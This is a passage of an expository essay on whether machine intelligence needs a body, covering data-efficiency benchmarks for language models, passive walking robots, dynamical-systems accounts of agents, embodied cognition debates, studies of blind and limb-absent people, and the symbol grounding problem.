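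The ratio exaggerates how inefficiently a model learns language, because Llama 3 was also learning law, chemistry, computer code and much else that children don't know. The BabyLM Challenge is a fairer test. Since 2023, its organisers have invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines.

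The usual test gives the model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here", and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. After the first round, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet in the way people plausibly do.

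*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) is less encouraging. It compared leading entries from the first three rounds with related studies and found that the models generally did not reach human level on tests of grammar. Training on material closer to what children hear had mixed effects, and putting simpler sentences first, as a rough imitation of childhood, did not help consistently. Methods that used the model's own predictions to decide what it trained on had more effect. For example, the winners of the third round trained less on words that were easy to predict.

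Even these models had advantages that children lack. Several went through their texts up to ten times, so a model with a limit of 100 million words could process a billion. The organisers first justified this by saying that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence. The training texts also often differed from what a child hears. Speech to children made up about a tenth of the material for the second round's winner and none of it for the third round's winner with 10 million words. The grammar test may also overstate models' ability, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keep the same limits for the fourth round and add a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

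People draw different conclusions from the gap. Long before language models, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars are possible. Zador thinks innate wiring lets animals learn quickly, while Sutton sees the gap as a sign that the models learn in the wrong way. Karpathy expects a large gap because the model's data have to replace evolution as well as childhood. Fellous and colleagues point out that infants learn from sights and sounds together, with the help of a body and other people, so counting words leaves out most of their experience.

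All of these could be true at once, and we can't work out from the totals how much each contributes. But the genome is too small for a child to have inherited anything like a copy of the missing text. At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text would take up 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times the capacity of the genome. If genes make up the difference, they must do it with compact rules that help a child learn a lot from little experience, as the wiring of a convolutional network helps it learn from fewer images.

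Researchers would have to vary genes, body and social contact one at a time to find out how much each contributes. BabyLM has run separate contests for models that also receive images and for models that learn by interacting with a larger model. These are steps in that direction, but the larger model in the second contest was trained on far more words than any child encounters.

### What a model inherits from its authors

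Language models complicate the argument that engineers can do in decades what took evolution billions of years, because the models learn from text written by people with evolved brains, bodies, and years of experience with objects and other people. A model that learns to solve a problem from this text doesn't show that intelligence could have arisen without that history. The text also contains knowledge accumulated by earlier generations, which no single brain could have produced.

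The same caution applies to the gap of 14 orders of magnitude between the computation used in the largest known training run and Cotra's figure for evolution. We can't conclude that natural selection wasted all the extra computation, because the model was trained on human writing, which is itself a product of natural selection and human learning. Language models therefore give little reason to think that engineers without such writing could match human intelligence with so much less computation than evolution used.

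But engineers on Earth do have human writing. If models can acquire human abilities from it, nobody needs to repeat the evolution of the people who wrote it, just as nobody needs to rediscover calculus to use it. Even if Cotra's estimate is right, its size would then matter little to whether engineers can succeed. The practical claim that engineers need to build a body would also be weaker, because a model could benefit from people's physical experience without having any of its own.

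How much training data can replace depends on what people have recorded. Patel, arguing Sutton's side, doubts that a language model trained only on text from 1900 could have come up with relativity. That would be a good test of whether a model can go beyond its sources, but almost nobody alive in 1900 would have passed it.

A more basic limit is that people can't describe how they use some of their abilities. Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and children learn to say "Paris" without reading how to move their tongues. Text contains the results of such abilities but very little about how to perform them. Pretraining on text is therefore a poor substitute for evolution in these cases, and engineers need other sources, such as video, recordings of movement or a robot's own attempts.

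## How body and surroundings share the work of the brain

Cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance partly because the bicycle does some of the balancing. A riderless bicycle rolling fast enough steers into a fall and rights itself. Many researchers think bodies and surroundings do much of what we usually credit to brains. If so, engineers who copy only the brain will leave something out, and they need to know what it is and whether a program could supply it.

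### Walking without control

Toys that walk down a ramp by themselves are more than a century old. The engineer Tad McGeer studied them in the 1980s because he thought builders of walking robots should follow the Wright brothers, who learned to control gliders before adding an engine. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine with stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. Gravity and inertia alone produced its walk. Started by hand at the top of a 2.5% slope, it settled into a steady 0.46 metres per second after a few steps.

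McGeer explained this steadiness with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses a fixed fraction of its energy of motion, while each step down the slope adds a fixed amount. Suppose it loses a fifth at each hit and gains one unit at each step. A wheel that hits the ground with ten units loses two and gains one, so it slows down, while a wheel with two units loses 0.4 and gains one, so it speeds up. Both approach five units, where the loss equals the gain, so the wheel settles into a steady speed without a controller.

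The machine's timing also came from its build, because the free leg swung forward like a pendulum. People also use their muscles to swing the leg faster than gravity would. When McGeer let his own leg dangle, a full swing took about 1.4 seconds, so walking like his machine would have taken him about 0.9 seconds per step. He actually took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds.

Engineers later replaced the slope with small motors. In *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) described three robots that could walk on level ground. The Cornell University robot had knees and arms, and got its energy from an ankle push at each step. Its control program had 68 lines and received about 20 bits of information per step.

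To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers divide the energy used by the weight times the distance travelled. They call the result the cost of transport. The Cornell robot weighed 125 newtons (12.7 kilograms), walked at 0.44 metres per second and used 11 watts, so its cost was

11 / (125 × 0.44) = 0.2,

about the same as a person's. In a draft from the previous year, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) estimated a cost of 3.2 for Asimo, a humanoid robot from Honda whose motors controlled every joint at all times. That is 16 times the human figure, although Scientific American reported a factor of about ten.

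| Walker | Cost of transport, all energy | Cost of transport, mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Asimo (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | – |

According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, the three robots used less energy than other powered robots, but on total energy only the Cornell robot did better than the estimate for Asimo. The Delft robot lost most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a powerful computer on a light, slow body, so their higher totals had little to do with their legs. Mechanical work is a fairer test of the design, and the Delft robot also did well by that measure. All three robots were far less capable than Asimo, which could turn, climb stairs and stand on one foot. The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and even at its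 best it succeeded on about 30% of attempts.

People often cite this comparison to show that a good body reduces the brain's work. It supports that point, but it also shows that computation and energy can make up for a less helpful body. Asimo walked by using computation and energy to do what the Cornell robot's legs did with almost none of either. Asimo still needed legs, so the comparison concerns how to divide the work between body and brain, not whether a machine can do without a body.

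A good body can also make a skill easier to learn. The MIT robot could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked before it had learned anything. A learning program then learned to move the ankles on level ground in as little as 10 to 20 minutes, using only trials on the real robot. When an attempt failed, the robot usually ended up standing still rather than falling over. The body helped in roughly the way pretraining helps a language model, by letting learning start from something that almost worked.

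### Agent and environment as one system

The slope matters to a passive walker as much as its legs do. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, proposed a general way to describe such cases. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. Beer treated the agent as one such system and its environment as another. Leaving out some fixed settings, his equations are

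dx_A/dt = A(x_A, S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E, M(x_A)).

Here x_A is the agent's state, a list of numbers for things like the activity of its neurons, and x_E is the state of the environment. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that state is changing. S(x_E) is the part of the environment's state that affects the agent through its senses, and M(x_A) is the part of the agent's state that affects the environment through its movements. A and E are the rules that turn these quantities into rates of change. Each equation contains the other system's state, so in general we can't solve either one alone, and the agent's behaviour is part of the solution to both.

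In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) applied this to a simulated agent small enough to analyse completely. Circles and diamonds fell towards it one at a time, and it could move left or right. It had to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Seven rays measured the distance to the object, and fourteen artificial neurons controlled the movement. Beer had used artificial evolution to set the strengths of their connections and a few other values. Apart from an adjustment to the sensory neurons, the whole model is

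dy/dt = −3

τ_i × ds_i/dt = −s_i + I_i(x, y; α) + Σ_j w_ji σ(s_j + θ_j)

dx/dt = 5 × [σ(s_13 + θ_13) − σ(s_14 + θ_14)].

In the first equation, y is the object's height above the agent, which falls at a constant speed. The second gives the state s_i of each neuron:

- −s_i makes the neuron's activity fade when nothing drives it.
- I_i is the input from a ray, which only the seven sensory neurons receive. It depends on the object's position and on its shape α, which is 0 for a circle and 1 for a diamond.
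- The sum is the input from other neurons, which the sensory neurons don't receive. The function σ converts each neuron's state, after adding a fixed bias θ_j, into an output between 0 and 1, and w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i.
- τ_i sets how slowly the neuron responds.

In the last equation, the two motor neurons pull in opposite directions, and the difference between their outputs changes x, the object's horizontal position relative to the agent. Because x is a distance between the two, it isn't a property of either one alone. A change in x changes what the rays detect, which changes the neurons and then x again.

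The best agent scored an average of 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It centred each object in its view, scanned back and forth across it, then stayed under a circle or moved away from a diamond. To explain this behaviour, Beer calculated the speed at which the agent would settle if the object were held at each point in its view. In a real trial the object's position in view keeps changing, and the neurons respond too slowly to keep up, so the agent overshoots and has to turn back, which produces the scanning. With faster neurons, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

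We can't say how much of a catch is due to the network and how much to the object, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The same network moves the agent differently under a different shape. Even with the same shape in the same part of its view, the agent can catch it on one trial and avoid it on another, if its neurons were in different states when the shape got there. But we can still study the parts. By analysing how they interact, Beer predicted that the agent would wrongly catch diamonds in two further ranges of width, much wider than any it had met during its evolution, and tests confirmed this.

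*The dynamics of perception and action* applies the same approach to people bouncing a ball on a racquet, balancing an object, braking a vehicle and steering while walking. Stable behaviour in these tasks can come from simple rules combined with the physics of the situation. In all of them, the relevant object is present and the person can respond to it continuously, which isn't true of planning a holiday or proving a theorem.

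Coupling also doesn't rule out reproducing the mind in software. Beer counted Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, among dynamical systems, and he ran his agent's brain, body and world on a computer. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, assumes that agent and environment affect each other only through variables at the boundary between them. The agent's next state then depends only on its present state and on what crosses the boundary. Engineers would have to reproduce the signals, but not everything behind them. This is difficult because the right signals depend on what the agent has just done, so a fixed recording won't work. A human body's boundary with the brain also carries hormones, blood sugar and temperature as well as sights and sounds.

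### Brooks's case against a central model

Robots of the 1970s usually took in sensor data, built an internal model of the room, used it to plan a series of actions, and then carried out the plan. They were slow, and a plan could fail if someone moved a chair. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots without a central model. Each had several layers of simple behaviours running at once. The lowest might steer away from obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors directly, and higher layers could override lower ones.

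One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. When Herbert found a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. That behaviour sent no message to the arm, which started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Herbert had no overall plan that could go out of date, so it could respond at once to a change in its surroundings or an unexpected opportunity. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* quotes Brooks's slogan, "the world is its own best model", with approval (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026).

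Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared more than three billion years ago, while people have had writing for only about five thousand years. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and respond to its surroundings, so engineers should solve movement and perception first. But as Hanson's lock-picking example illustrates, how long something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it was. Engineers have since produced fluent language in machines that can't move, so they, at least, don't have to follow evolution's order.

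Critics took Brooks to be rejecting all internal representation. He later replied, in a comment quoted in the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, that he had allowed "representations which are partial models of the world" and objected only to traditional schemes and explicit goals. This weaker position is easier to defend. The robot Herbert could use the world as its model because the cans were in front of it. Someone deciding whether to move to another city has to consider streets they can't see and a job they don't yet have. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry", and the ability to solve them seems to be much of what makes human intelligence unusual.

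Oren Etzioni accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real surroundings, but in *Intelligence without Robots* he argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He suggested having software agents work in real operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. A program that deletes a file and then has to work without it is also coupled to its surroundings. It learns in a world that changes in response to its actions, although it won't learn how cups tip over.

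### Learning by acting

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein showed ten pairs of kittens nearly the same sights while letting only one kitten in each pair control what it saw. They raised eight of the pairs in darkness until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and pulleys transferred its movements to a small gondola carrying the other, so the passive kitten saw much the same scene change in much the same way.

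Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use vision to guide their movements. A normal kitten stretches out its paws when lowered towards a table, and avoids stepping onto glass above a deep drop. The active kittens did both, but the passive ones did not reach out and stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow side. The passive kittens' eyes responded normally to light, so the researchers concluded that kittens have to see the results of their own movements to develop these skills.

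The experiment is good evidence that control over the input can matter as well as the input itself. But it used few animals, and all the tests measured visually guided movement. A kitten that had never walked in the light might have seen the drop without having learned what to do about it. The passive kittens may also have paid less attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk around, but had something interesting to watch, could also learn to avoid a drop. The handicap also disappeared quickly. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens from the dark-raised pairs passed the tests.

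Rafiee and Sutton make a similar argument about AI. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict that amber follows green, but in their view it wouldn't know what to do if the light broke, because it has learned what usually happens but not how to change it. The example is convincing for a system that has seen only working traffic lights. But a larger collection of videos would also show people repairing them, and a system can learn something about causes by watching others. How much it can learn this way is an experimental question that the kitten experiment doesn't settle.

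A creature's body can also affect how quickly it learns. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) describes how Agrim Gupta, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Stanford University evolved simulated creatures with a spherical head and jointed limbs. Each run began with 576 different bodies. All the creatures had the same senses, network architecture and learning method, and each had to learn to control its own body from scratch. Some had to cross flat ground, some had to cross rough ground with hills, steps and ridges, and some had to push a block across the rough ground.

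After learning, each creature competed against three others at the same task. The winner produced one offspring with a single change to its limbs or joints, and the offspring had to learn the task without inheriting anything its parent had learned. Each run ended after 4,000 bodies, when the survivors had been through about ten generations on average. The researchers completed three runs in each of the three settings, for a total of about 36,000 bodies. The most successful bodies learned the task in half the time their earliest ancestors had needed.

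The researchers also took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as going around obstacles or pushing a box up a slope. Bodies that had evolved on rough ground did better than those from flat ground, and bodies that had evolved to push the block did best. The evolved bodies were therefore useful beyond their original task. In the 1890s, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had suggested that selection could favour creatures that learn a useful behaviour more easily, until their descendants quickly learn what once took long practice. The simulation is a clear example of this, with the advantage coming from the shape of the body.

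According to Stanford HAI's account, the results suggest that embodiment is key to the evolution of intelligence. That claim goes further than the experiment, which compared learners with different bodies but included none without a body. The tests also consisted of walking, climbing and pushing, where we would expect a good body to help. They didn't measure whether creatures with better bodies would also learn arithmetic faster. The result is still encouraging for engineers who want to build robots, because it took only ten generations, all in simulation.

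### Bodily needs and good judgment

The examples so far concern movement, which some would call a preliminary to intelligence. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that reasoning also depends on the body. An animal must keep its temperature, blood chemistry and energy within limits to survive, and much of the brain helps to do this. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he argued that reasoning evolved on top of this regulation and out of the same machinery.

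Damasio proposed that past experience links a situation to a change in the body, such as a faster heartbeat or a tightening gut. When a similar situation comes up, we feel that change again, and the feeling marks an option as bad before we have worked out the consequences. He called these feelings somatic markers. They would explain how people can decide without comparing every option in detail.

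His main evidence came from patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One of them, whom he called Elliot, did well on intelligence tests after an operation to remove a tumour, but he could no longer manage his work or his money. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then devised a card game to measure the problem. Players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large losses mean the player loses a net $250 on every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but the player gains a net $250 on every ten.

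In a 1997 experiment, ten healthy people and six patients played a card game with good and bad decks. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, though they couldn't yet say what was wrong with it, and they gradually moved to the good decks. The patients didn't sweat in anticipation and kept choosing badly, even the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad.

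Sweating could be a result of the brain's judgment rather than a cause of it, so this finding doesn't show that the signal has to come from the body. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions during the game and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. People whose spinal injuries block many of the signals from the body have also played normally. Damasio allowed for this, because he thought the brain could often skip the body and activate its own representation of the bodily state, in what he called an "as-if" loop. If a brain can do that, software could in principle do the same.

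Ben Medlock, who co-founded the keyboard company SwiftKey, applied Damasio's view to machines in a 2017 essay. He argued that cells were responding to what helped or harmed them long before animals had brains, and that our concepts grew out of these needs. On this account, organisms don't start with a neutral description of the world and then reason about it. In his view, AI that works only with abstract symbols lacks what makes human thinking so adaptable. Rafiee and Sutton explain that needs could matter so much because any two situations are alike in countless ways, and a creature that has to stay alive can ignore the similarities that make no difference to it.

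Most of the evidence for Medlock's claim is about history. Hunger and danger very plausibly shaped what human brains treat as important, and Damasio's patients show that people who can reason but no longer weigh outcomes properly make terrible decisions. A machine therefore needs some way to tell what matters. Reinforcement learning already provides a simple version, since the system learns to predict how much reward will follow each situation. Engineers choose that reward, whereas an animal's standards come from its own need to survive. This difference matters for performance only if standards set from outside lead to worse decisions, and neither Damasio's patients nor Medlock's argument shows that they do.

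### Whether the body is part of the mind

In a talk titled *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer said the proper unit for studying how behaviour is produced is the brain, body and environment together. His claim is about explanation, but some philosophers go further and say that the whole system does the thinking. Adams and Aizawa object that coupling alone can't establish this, and give the example of a thermostat. Its metal strip expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, and this movement turns the air conditioning on and off, which changes the temperature. The strip and the room are coupled in both directions, but the expansion takes place only in the strip.

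They also mocked the inference with a riddle. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to a mathematician. They think of thinking as a particular kind of process, one that works on states with a meaning of their own, unlike written words, whose meanings people assign. So far as we know, such processes occur in brains. They accept that such processes could in principle occur in bodies or tools too, but somebody would have to find them there.

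Clark replied that the riddle is the wrong question. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet we count neurons as parts of a thinking system. He asks instead whether a component, including a hand or a notebook, plays the right role in the whole. Richard Menary added that the argument doesn't assume a thinker who is already complete without the pencil. When someone does long division on paper, the writing is one of the steps, and the person may be unable to do the calculation without it.

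*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) answers Adams and Aizawa with a simulation of two agents that interact through sound. The networks of the coupled agents behaved in ways that were mathematically impossible for either network alone. As a simple illustration, a system can't swing back and forth if its state is a single number and its rate of change depends only on that number. At any given value it always moves in the same direction, so it can't rise through that value and later fall back through it. Two such systems can swing back and forth if each affects the other.

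This refutes the claim that a coupled system is merely the sum of its parts, but Adams and Aizawa's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can fall into step, which neither could do alone, yet we don't conclude that either clock is part of the other's mechanism. The swinging belongs to the pair, but the simulation can't settle whether it counts as thinking.

Other philosophers want a test for what counts as part of a mechanism. Under Carl Craver's test, which David Kaplan applied to this dispute, something is a part if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes it. A child's fingers may pass when she counts on them, because holding them still disrupts the counting and giving her a new sum makes them move. But the blood supply seems to pass too, because thinking alters blood flow in the brain and cutting off the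 flow stops the thinking. Defenders of the test have to separate specific effects from general ones, such as keeping cells alive, and it isn't obvious which kind hormones or a racing heart would have.

On the evidence from walking robots, kittens and card games, Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling doesn't by itself make the body part of the mind. But engineers don't need to settle the dispute. Clark counts things outside the skull as parts of the mind because of the role they play, regardless of what they are made of or where they are. If he is right, a program that did the same job as the body could take its place. Someone who thinks the body is irreplaceable has to reject Clark's premise and explain what a living body contributes beyond the job it does.

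## What can be known without a body or a sense

Studying people born without a sense or a limb can help show what bodies contribute to knowledge. If we build our concepts from what we see, feel and do, someone who has never seen should understand colour poorly, and someone who has never had arms should struggle to understand what other people do with theirs. The philosopher John Locke took this view of colour. He accepted that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow, but thought the person might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture.

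### Appearance and colour without sight

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults who were born blind and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles of similar animals, separately for shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers calculated how often members of each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's results with those of the sighted laboratory group. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

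They also measured how consistently sighted people described each feature. Their measure is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen descriptions of the same animal use the same word.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the feature that sighted people describe most consistently. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

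The blind group's errors fit this explanation. When sorting by skin texture, sighted people put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate pile, while blind people did not separate them from other land mammals. When sorting by colour, blind people, unlike sighted people, tended slightly to group closely related animals together, as if they had guessed that relatives share a colour.

The finding about colour doesn't rule out learning from descriptions, because blind people may remember descriptions well but have heard too few of them. People can name an elephant's colour when a researcher asks, but they seldom mention it in conversation because everyone already knows it. In a reply published the same year, Markus Ostarek and colleagues argued that sighted people's language gives blind people little help with the typical colours of animals.

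Inference also leaves out fine detail. When blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size, the average order was nearly the same in both groups, but individual blind people distinguished fewer of the animals. They agreed with the online group's ranking about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups in this study judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

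Blind people seem to understand why things have the colours they do better than they know the colours themselves. In Kim, Aheimer and colleagues' *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), blind and sighted people both thought that two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The colour of a stop sign is part of how it works, while a car can be any colour its owner likes. But only about half of the blind people in this line of research called bananas yellow. Locke expected the reverse, that a blind person could learn such simple facts but would lack the deeper understanding.

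Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested whether people can predict how an object looks from what it is for. They made 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Many colours help the first object in each pair do its job, but not the second. Nineteen adults who were born blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours each object would have.

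On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, while another sighted person's correlated at 0.72. Other people had rated how much each object's colour helps it function, and these ratings predicted blind and sighted people's estimates almost equally well. When asked to explain their answers, sighted people mentioned books they owned, while blind people said that fairy tales are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

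Blind people also acquire, at least in part, links between colour and the other senses that have no obvious reason behind them. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

These experiments show that people can reason well about a property they have never perceived. They don't address what it is like to see red, which is a question about consciousness. Blind people also don't always use what they know about colour. According to *Haptic Compensation*, most of the blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they ignored colour when sorting them into groups.

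### Recognising actions without arms

When we watch someone act, brain areas that we use to move become active. Motor simulation theories explain this as a kind of unconscious imitation. On this view, we recognise what a violinist is doing because our brain prepares the same movements, and we know what we would be doing if we made them. If this is right, people born without arms should have trouble recognising actions that use arms.

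Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, and despite some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people. Like other people, they also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless the next position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation, but these participants could not simulate the movements.

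Vannuscorps and Caramazza later qualified their conclusion. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three people to the original five and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. Only three of the eight had no arms. The other five had some part of an arm or hand, and one had working hands just below her shoulders.

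In one experiment, participants watched longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar, until they could name each one. The people without typical arms needed no more of the clip than the others did. In another experiment, the actor appeared only as twelve moving dots, most of them at the main joints. The seven people without typical arms who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the people with typical limbs. For the other 20 actions, such as walking backwards, their median was 18 and the comparison group's was 17. Both groups recognised nearly all the arm actions when an actor mimed them in full view.

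Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and fall back on simulation when they can't see the action well enough. For example, silently copying a movement might keep it in memory long enough to work out what it is. Having arms appears to help people recognise difficult actions and to make little or no difference with easy ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from very few people, who differed a lot from one another. Studies of facial expressions have found something similar. According to *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth still recognise other people's expressions efficiently.

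### The action-sentence compatibility effect

Some psychologists think we also simulate actions when we read or hear about them. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported what became some of the best-known evidence for this view. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". In the first experiment, 35 people answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1,766.

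Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that understanding the sentence involves simulating the action, which prepares the hand to move the same way. If they were right, the system that controls our movements would also help us understand language, and a machine that had never moved would lack part of what we use to understand it.

In Morey, Kaschak and colleagues' *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), 18 laboratories repeated one version of the experiment. The researchers, who included Glenberg, published their methods in advance and decided that any effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. After exclusions, they had data from 1,278 people, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. By our calculation from the published averages, native English speakers took 1,935 milliseconds to start moving whether or not the directions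 matched.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper about embodied language, offers the possible defence that a real effect may have gone in opposite directions for different people and cancelled out. In almost every laboratory, the results formed two clusters, with some people faster when the directions matched and others faster when they didn't. The procedure was also complicated, because participants had to decide on each trial whether to respond, and the direction of the response kept changing.

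But the design could produce two clusters without any such effect. The researchers timed responses from the start of each recorded sentence, and the recordings lasted between one and two seconds. Different participants heard different sentences in the matching condition, so those whose matching sentences happened to be short would seem to show a positive effect, and those with long ones a negative effect.

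Even a reliable effect would need careful interpretation, because *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that people may react to the last few words, such as "to you", without simulating the meaning of the whole sentence. Morey and colleagues note that their result doesn't affect other evidence, such as brain scans that show activity in motor areas during language processing. But that activity may result from understanding the sentence, just as a smile can result from understanding a joke. The case that people need their motor system to understand language is therefore considerably weaker than it looked in 2002, though the experiment doesn't rule out a smaller role for the motor system.

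### Why these cases can't settle the question

Like Helen Keller, the people in these studies lack only part of what a body provides. A blind child can stroke a dog, hear it bark and ask questions about it. Someone without arms has watched other people use theirs, and may do many things with their feet that others do with their hands. Human brains also adapt. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, people born blind have extra capacity for language because a region at the back of the brain that normally handles vision responds to it.

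People can therefore do without any one of several sources of knowledge, but that does not mean they could do without all of them at once. Everyone in these studies also grew up among people who talked to them and cared for them. Nobody could raise a child with no senses, no movement and no company, but engineers have built systems that learned from text alone.

### Whether words can refer to things

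In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in such a system could mean anything. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, but someone with no first language would never learn what any of the words meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

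Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the world through the senses and let the others build on them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify a zebra the first time she sees one. Harnad and colleagues later found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the rest. A learner could therefore get most of a vocabulary from language if she learned a small part of it some other way. In *Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad says that language models lack even this small part because they have no sensory and motor connection between words and things. He suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints that are built into human language and become apparent at large scale.

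Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

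At first the islander notices nothing, because the octopus can handle small talk. Even when she describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea without raising suspicion. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help her. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

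As a prediction about what language models can do, this has proved wrong, because current chatbots readily suggest ways to use sticks against a bear. They were trained on far more text than two islanders would ever write, including instructions from people who have made weapons and met bears. The octopus might well fail with only the islanders' messages to learn from, but that would be because those messages contain too little information about sticks. It wouldn't show that no collection of text could contain enough.

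Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is harder to test. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A system that receives only words has access to only one side of this relation. If we accept the definition, it follows almost directly that the system can't learn meaning, but this doesn't tell us which tasks it will fail.

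Words may also reveal a good deal about things the reader has never perceived. Colours are related to one another in definite ways, and so are the words for them. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that linked colour names to the numbers a computer uses to display them. The largest models could then work out roughly where other colours belonged. They had evidently learned much about how colours are arranged from text, and needed only a few examples to match the names to the actual colours. Blind people can similarly know that red is closer to orange than to blue.

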